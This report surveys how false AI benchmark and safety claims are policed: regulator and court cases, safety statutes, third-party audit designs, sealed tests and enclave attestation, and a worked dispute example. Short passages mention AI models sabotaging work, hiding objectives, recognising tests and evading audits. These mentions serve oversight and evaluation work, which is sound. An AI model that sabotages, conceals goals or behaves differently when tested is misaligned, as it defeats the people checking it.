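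Besides the 53% figure, the case depended on *substantiation*, the requirement in US advertising law that an advertiser already have adequate evidence when it makes a factual claim. A company that guesses a number breaks this rule even if the number turns out to be right. The order against Workado requires evidence that is "competent and reliable" and sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. For an AI model, this plausibly means enough trials of the version now on sale, on tasks like those the customers have. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), notes that standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably call for information about both testing and training.

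The FTC made its order against Workado final on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado must keep its evidence, email its customers about the settlement and send the FTC regular compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, but its published terms include no payment. The proposed version also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, which would help outsiders more than a report to the agency would.

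State governments can use their own consumer laws against false claims. On September 18, 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate. The Attorney General found these figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid nothing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

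To substantiate the rate it advertised, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error, by the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures. A competent reviewer would also have had to check each summary against the patient's record, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. The settlement does not establish the true rate, but it requires Pieces to disclose its accuracy metrics clearly, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states don't need a special AI law to bring such a case.

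Customers can also sue, and these suits can cost vendors much more. Apple settled for $250 million with customers over AI features it had marketed before they were available, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader policy on AI accuracy. According to the summary in Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that AI systems with "undisclosed ideological objectives" break the law against deceptive practices. The foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, both asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal on free-speech grounds. EFF (2026) argues that developers make subjective choices at every stage of building a model, so the FTC has no "unaltered" version against which to measure distortion. The trade group ACT supports action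 against companies that materially misstate a product's accuracy, but wants the FTC to prove the misstatement in each case.

These objections are persuasive. The FTC could compare Workado's claim of 98% accuracy with test results on texts of known origin. It has no comparable test for whether a developer's political aims have made a model less accurate on a disputed question.

### Complaints to the advertising industry

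A company that wants to stop a rival's advertisement without suing can complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the US advertising industry set up to police itself. The NAD asks the advertiser for its evidence and recommends changes. It cannot fine advertisers or force them to comply, but it can refer them to the FTC if they refuse.

IBM brought several complaints against Oracle to the NAD. In November 2012 the NAD considered an Oracle advertisement that claimed its Exadata server was "5x Faster Than IBM" and offered $10 million to any customer who found otherwise. Oracle had dropped the advertisement, and BBB National Programs' *NAD Determines Oracle Acted Properly in Discontinuing Performance Claim* (2012) called this necessary.

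In another advertisement, Oracle claimed "20x faster", based on one European retailer that had replaced an IBM system. The NAD decided that readers would reasonably take this to mean that most Exadata systems beat most IBM systems by that much. An appeal panel then found from Oracle's own web page that the retailer's system had run *up to* 20 times faster, and only in one type of task. The gain was smaller in others, such as loading data, according to BBB National Programs' *NARB Finds Oracle Took Necessary Action in Discontinuing Comparative Performance Claims*.

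Oracle had explained the comparison on its website. According to BBB National Programs, the NAD said this was insufficient and that even a prominent disclosure in the advertisement would not have helped, because a disclosure cannot cure a false claim. The NAD applied the same principle when it told Oracle to stop saying that another of its servers ran software "twice as fast as IBM's fastest computer".

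AI vendors make claims of this type. Readers could take Nvidia's headline of "up to 50x Better Performance" as a typical result, despite the words "up to". OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because its ARC-AGI-3 scores were accurate. But if the NAD decided that readers would take the ARC-AGI-3 row to mean Astra had beaten the other models under equal conditions, a footnote could not make the claim acceptable.

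### When a rival sues

The Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, also allows a company to sue over false advertising. The company must show that:

- the defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact about a product in commercial advertising;
- the statement deceived customers or was likely to;
- it mattered to their decision to buy;
- the product was sold across state lines, which is rarely in doubt for AI;
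- the statement harmed the company that is suing, or probably would.

A court can presume that a literally false statement deceived people. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke gives the example of a product advertised as "AI-powered" that contains no AI. If the statement is only misleading, the company suing needs evidence of how customers understood it, usually from a survey.

Ambiguity therefore protects the advertiser. In March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a suit between two bourbon makers that both claimed to be the first African American-owned company to distil bourbon. One had opened a distillery in 2020, and the other's owners had distilled their brand at another company's distillery two years earlier. The Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) explains in *CA6 interprets literal falsity narrowly but says materiality implements the standing requirement* that the company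 that sued could not point to an unambiguously false statement or show that anyone was deceived. "Fastest AI chip" is at least as ambiguous as "first". To sue over Nvidia's "2x faster" claim of 2023, AMD would probably have needed proof that customers misunderstood it, and could have begun with the news headline that misread it.

Showing that a rival used a poor method may not be enough either. Johnson & Johnson advertised a study in which patients on its prostate cancer drug had roughly half the risk of death of patients on Bayer's. The study used existing records instead of assigning patients to a drug at random, and Bayer alleged severe flaws. On April 17, 2026, a New York court refused to stop the advertising while the case continued (Tushnet, 2026, *Bayer can’t enjoin J&J’s cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes*). An AI vendor that objects to a rival's test harness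 would face a similar problem, because a debatable harness doesn't make the resulting score false.

Some claims are easier to attack because they rely on results from a different version of the product. Fella advertised an average weight loss of 22.5% for an oral version of the drug tirzepatide, but the figure came from Eli Lilly's trial of the injected version. Meta similarly cited an Arena rating for an unreleased version of Llama 4, although it labelled that version experimental. When Lilly sued, Fella argued that Lilly could not do so without matching its lost sales almost one for one to Fella's gains. According to *drug makers face rocky road in making claims against sellers* (Tushnet, 2026), the court disagreed. Lilly had to allege a commercial interest that the law protects and a harm that followed directly from the false claim, and it had done both.

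Winning damages takes more evidence than starting a case. Roberts and Tushnet (2025) criticised an appeal ruling that, in their reading, stops a jury from inferring harm when a company knowingly built an advertising campaign on a falsehood. They argued that the ruling would encourage false advertising. Their concern applies strongly to AI, because customers choose a model for many reasons and a rival can seldom prove which sales it lost because of one benchmark score.

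Whether a company can sue also depends on what the false claim is about. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that in May 2026 another appeals court held that companies cannot sue under this part of the Lanham Act over a false claim to have been first to market. The court reasoned that such a claim does not describe a product's "nature, characteristics, [or] qualities". A vendor that lies about launching first might therefore avoid liability under this provision, but a false speed or accuracy figure plainly describes the product.

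Vendors can use the same laws against their critics. DoubleVerify, which sells tools for detecting fake visitors to online advertisements, sued a competitor whose report said that such tools regularly missed them. DoubleVerify alleged that at least 62 of the report's 115 screenshots had no apparent connection to its customers. A court let most of the disparagement claims go ahead (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*), but it has not found the report false. Even a weak suit is expensive to defend, so an evaluator that publishes a critical report about an AI product should keep its evidence. An evaluator that sells a rival product faces a greater legal risk, since a court is more likely to treat its report as advertising.

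### OpenEvidence and Doximity

The best-known recent lawsuit between AI vendors involved OpenEvidence and Doximity and ended in a settlement. OpenEvidence offers doctors a free AI search engine that answers from medical journals. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Doximity runs a professional network for doctors and sells a competing assistant.

OpenEvidence sued Doximity in June 2025, accusing it of using people posing as doctors to steal trade secrets. Doximity denied this and sued in return, alleging that OpenEvidence promoted itself with false claims (Van Alstin, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*). In August Doximity bought Pathway Medical, a smaller rival that OpenEvidence was also suing. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October but planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway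 Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025).

OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026, about 16 months after the first suit (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). A settlement can end a dispute without deciding whose advertising was accurate, so doctors choosing between the products learned little from this one. They could learn more from an outside test that Fortune covered in July. The test ranked Doximity first, and OpenEvidence contested its own score.

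Other cases move just as slowly. Phreesia, a health-software company, sued its rival Luma Health in 2024 over alleged false advertising. Luma asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint in June 2025, and the judge was still dealing with the request nine months later, according to an order in *Phreesia, Inc. v. Luma Health, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Delaware, 2026). AI vendors replace their models several times in that period, so a vendor may no longer sell a model by the time a court rules on a benchmark claim about it.

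### What listed companies owe investors

Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids a listed company to make a false statement that would matter to investors, or to make such a statement misleading by leaving out a fact. US securities law does not require the company to publish benchmark scores, but the rule applies to any it publishes that would matter to investors. Investors who sue under the rule must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

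The standard is stricter for the registration statement that a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can recover losses caused by a material falsehood in that document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Both rules now apply to Anthropic, so a safety claim in its registration statement carries more legal risk than the same words in a blog post from 2025.

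Courts excuse vague praise, which lawyers call *puffery*, because no reasonable investor relies on it. A claim such as "98% on FrontierMath" is specific enough to check. Anthropic's phrase "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is closer to puffery, though a court might disagree if the company's own tests had shown otherwise.

In a 2026 fraud case, Delaware Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick limited this defence for AI, ruling partly against a company over its AI claims. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) concludes that a company can be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it isn't. This kind of fraud claim can also affect startups, because it doesn't depend on a company's shares being listed.

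Shareholder lawsuits can cost a company far more than a benchmark body's fine. In December 2025, Doximity agreed to pay $31 million to shareholders who said it had misled them about its number of active users. They would recover an average of about 32 cents a share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Doximity Will Pay $31 Million to End Shareholder Suit* (2025). The disputed claim was not about AI, but a false claim about a model's abilities could lead to the same kind of suit if the vendor's share price fell when the truth came out.

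### Legal duties on safety statements

Advertising law applies to a safety claim only if customers relied on it, and securities law applies only if the claim mattered to investors. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires neither. It prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

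SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must not misstate whether they are following it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not cover many of the claims that vendors dispute. A false mathematics score or a misleading figure for ordinary hallucinations does not breach it. The law also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Anthropic would probably have a good defence if anyone challenged its description of Mythos 5 as better aligned than its rivals, since its audits had missed the problem. Companies can also weaken their frameworks under SB 53, but a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons.

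New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but takes effect later, on January 1, 2027, and has higher penalties. If a large developer breaks the law, including by making false statements, the state's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models for giving it incorrect or misleading information. It has had this power since August 2, 2026, along with the power to demand documents and test a model itself. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice and use it to show that they comply, or they can demonstrate compliance another way. Models on the market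 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for misleading the Commission about a safety test, compared with at most $1 million for a single false statement in California.

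## Designing an arrangement that makes claims credible

A fine deters a vendor from publishing a false score only if somebody can show that the score is false. That depends on decisions made long before the dispute: who writes the rules, who chooses and pays the tester, what the tester can see, who may object, what the public learns, and what the penalty is for a false claim.

The table compares five arrangements. In a *market for evaluation*, testing firms compete to sell their work to vendors, customers or insurers, perhaps under a government licence. California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

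| | Competitor review | Benchmark owner | Paid auditor | Government institute | Market for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The competitors | The owner | Vendor and auditor, by contract | The institute | A licensing body, or each tester |
| Who chooses and pays the tester? | Vendors test themselves | The owner, from grants, sales or vendors' money | The vendor | The government | Whoever buys the test |
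| What can the tester see? | Rivals' code and logs | The model's answers | Internal records, if the contract allows | What the vendor volunteers, or public weights | Whatever the buyer can arrange |
| Who may object? | Any competitor in the round | Anyone, but the owner decides | The vendor, on a draft | Usually nobody, formally | Depends on the licence |
| What does the public learn? | Results and code, but not the objections | Scores, but few questions | Often only a summary | What the institute releases | Depends on the buyer |
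| What does a false claim cost? | Withdrawal or a ban | Removal from the list | An unfavourable report | Bad publicity | Loss of a certificate |

Competitor review works well for claims about chip speed because rivals can find rule violations in the code. It works less well for safety claims because no vendor wants to show its rivals a weakness it hasn't fixed. Government institutes don't need vendors' money, but they still need vendors' permission to see unreleased models. A market for testing could supply more testers, but if vendors buy the tests, they can choose lenient testers.

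### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on this last problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The state already recertified auditors every two years, let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could ban auditors who cheated.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

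With the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within ten days or so. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
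- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

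Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a plant could use a bribe to undo the effect of a higher fee, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the repeat checks. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

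The same basic conflict of interest exists in AI, because a vendor that hires its own evaluator can replace it after a bad report. Repeat checks can also be used in AI, and they are easier in one way, because a second tester can run the same version of a model on the same questions, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be checked.

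Random assignment is harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that perhaps a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Their organisations specialise, so a lottery among those qualified to test for deception might have very few entrants.

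Paying testers for accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare their results with. A second tester can provide one for a coding score, but not for whether a model has a hidden objective. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity or water, and had done so to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Without a regulator willing to act, honest audits might not have reduced pollution.

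### The proposal for frontier AI audits

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). A paper he and colleagues published in January 2026 is the most detailed plan for such audits so far. Many of its contributors work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would get more work if vendors accepted the plan.

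The plan covers safety and security claims in four areas: misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. A claim to have the best coding model would mostly fall outside it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can give a false picture of its maker. The company may use a more dangerous version internally, relax a safety filter after the audit, or leave its stored model weights poorly protected even though its public service is secure.

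The plan has four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which tell readers how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor must assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | The company's statements are mostly true | $300,000–$600,000 |
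| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | The samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | The monitoring tools work | Several million dollars a year |
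| AAL-4 | Continuous | Surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 matters most for disputed claims, because at that level the auditor repeats a sample of the vendor's own tests and can see results that the vendor left out. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues guessed that one might be ready in early 2027 and the other in late 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

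Auditors would need versions of a model without safeguards to learn how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. To prevent leaks, they could work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Current laws rarely secure this much access. Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that seven laws and guidelines call for with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and the access was never sufficient for every claim. Singapore's AI Verify programme came closest, partly because many of its claims are narrow enough to test from outside. California's SB 53 had the widest gap. It dropped the outside safety checks proposed in an earlier bill, SB 1047.

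To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that everyone involved disclose any ties. People moving between auditors and vendors would have to wait before working on the other side. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. An auditor should also avoid depending on one client. Financial rules often cap a single client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but AI may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier vendors.

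They think a fixed fee is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for another contract from the vendor. They suggest that insurers, customers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator could pay instead of the vendor, but don't recommend one over the others. The Gujarat results support using a pool, provided that the vendor doesn't choose the auditor either.

### The first audits

METR reviewed Anthropic's methods and evidence for a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage work. In another case, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. AVERI plans pilot projects, but Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly".

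SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

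The companies will apparently hire the auditors themselves, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her question has no answer in the agreement's published commitments.

### Cost, speed, secrecy and capture

Audits are expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of tokens, more than the low estimate for an AAL-1 audit, and OpenAI paid for the credits. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the point at which SB 53's stricter duties begin, would spend about 0.1% of that revenue on an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that automation should cut some costs and that only the riskiest systems need the higher levels. They concede that a small start-up might abandon a product rather than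 pay for an audit.

Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about three months of GPT-6 Astra, so an AAL-2 audit of the older model might have ended after the newer one was on sale. The proposed solution is to let certificates lapse when the system changes, monitor fast-changing parts automatically and review the company's procedures once or twice a year. This would keep old certificates from misleading people, but a vendor that constantly updates its models might rarely have a valid one.

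Vendors worry that auditors will leak secrets, but the public has reason to worry if audit reports are kept secret. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair, though readers would still have to trust the auditor.

That makes capture the most serious objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues oppose protecting vendors from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. They also want a body like the one that has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and people from outside both AI and auditing would hold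 many of its board seats. It would probably need new laws, and until it exists Brundage and colleagues rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, many of whom can't tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Committing to a test and sealing the questions

Some technical methods reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. The simplest stops a tester from changing the test after seeing the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their measures and criteria for success in advance. A tester can do this without revealing secret questions:

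1. The tester puts the questions, answer key, harness, number of attempts and pass mark into one file, along with a long random number. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guesses.
2. It publishes the file's checksum.
3. It runs the test and reports the result.
4. If someone objects, an arbitrator reads the file and recalculates the checksum. A match shows that the tester didn't change the plan.

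A dishonest tester could still register ten plans and reveal only the one that gave a good result. A public register can prevent this if it numbers every plan and requires a result for each, but it can't reveal practice runs that nobody registered.

Held-out questions also need protection during the test. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026 with images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, keeps its test data in a closed environment. This works if developers hand over their models. Most vendors of closed models won't, so evaluators usually have to send the questions to the vendors' servers.

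### Proving which model took the test

A *secure enclave* is a protected computing environment whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Schnabl and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using such hardware to let auditors and users verify test results without seeing the vendor's model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works in practice:

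1. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise its digital signature.
2. The vendor or the evaluator rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. The chip records a checksum of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list. This signed record is an *attestation*.
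4. Both sides compare the checksums with those of the public source code they expect. They send their data only if everything matches.
5. The vendor uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted. Each side can hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the evaluator and shuts down.

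If the enclave also signs checksums of the model's weights and the test questions, the record ties the score to that exact model and test.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons' AILuminate, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined, which wrote the software for the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

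Attestation still requires trust in the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this and cite BadRAM, a practical attack on this type of protection. Trask and colleagues argue that, as long as the software has no exploitable flaw, the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to conspire to break the guarantees. In the pilot, though, Google owned both the cloud and the model, so a provider with no stake in the result would have been more reassuring. The pilot also used a single H100 chip, and the largest models need many.

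An attestation also doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that would sign a model's answers so users could trace them to particular weights. Even with perfect attestation, the answer key could contain errors, the test could measure the wrong ability, or the model could recognise that it is being tested. Sealed questions make errors in the answer key harder to find, because the vendor can't inspect it.

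### A dispute from start to finish

No existing body handles disputes like the following one, but the example draws on arrangements that people have tried or proposed. Suppose a vendor called Alder claims that its new model is the best at coding, with a benchmark score of 84% against 79% for a model from its rival, Birch. Alder also claims that its model takes a harmful action in no more than 1 in 1,000 office tasks. Birch objects that the coding comparison used different harnesses for the two models and that Alder's safety test was too easy.

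An independent panel handles the dispute, and a levy on all vendors pays the testers. Birch must put down a deposit, which it loses if it has no arguable case. It must also let the testers use its model on the same terms as they use Alder's.

| Day | What happens | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder publishes its claims, with the model version, harness, settings and number of trials | All of these |
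| 7 | Birch files its objection by the deadline | The objection |
| 10 | The panel draws a coding tester and a safety tester by lot from qualified firms without ties to either company | The testers' names and fees |
| 14 | The testers register their plans | Checksums, pass marks and numbers of tasks |
| 15–28 | The testers run both models in enclaves on an unrelated company's cloud, and another firm repeats a random 20% of the work | Nothing yet |
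| 29–33 | Both companies read the draft and may contest errors | Nothing yet |
| 35 | The panel rules | Results, objections and replies |
| 38 | Alder corrects its claims by the deadline | The corrections |

The safety tester uses Alder's model with the safeguards that customers get. It also buys an ordinary account and compares a sample of answers from the two, in case Alder supplied a different version.

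The coding tester gives both models 400 held-out tasks, first in a common harness and then in each vendor's own. In the common harness, Alder's model solves 300 tasks and Birch's solves 294, including 30 that only Alder's solves and 24 that only Birch's solves. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. In the vendors' own harnesses, Alder's model solves 336 tasks and Birch's solves 316, including 46 that only Alder's solves and 26 that only Birch's solves. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2.5% of the time.

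To test the safety claim, the tester runs 6,000 different office tasks. A model that fails exactly once in 1,000 tasks would average six failures, so the registered plan allows three verdicts. Eleven or more failures would refute the claim, because a model within Alder's limit would have less than a 5% chance of failing that often. One failure or none would support it. Two to ten failures would leave it unproven, and Alder would have to publish the measured count instead.

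The tester finds 14 failures. Alder may read the records of those 14 tasks but not the other tasks. It contests all 14 failures, and an arbitrator decides that two were grading mistakes. The remaining 12 still refute the claim, and the tester replaces the 14 tasks that Alder has now seen.

Alder must withdraw the claim "best at coding". It may say that its model scored higher when each vendor used its own harness, as long as it prints the common-harness scores beside that result. It must also replace "no more than 1 in 1,000" with "12 failures in 6,000 tasks". Alder must publish both corrections wherever the original claims appeared, and the panel keeps the old wording in a public register. If Alder refuses, it loses the right to advertise scores from the benchmark, and the panel sends the evidence to a regulator. If Alder has already replaced the model, the ruling still applies to the old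 version, and Alder can't reuse either claim for the new one without a new test.
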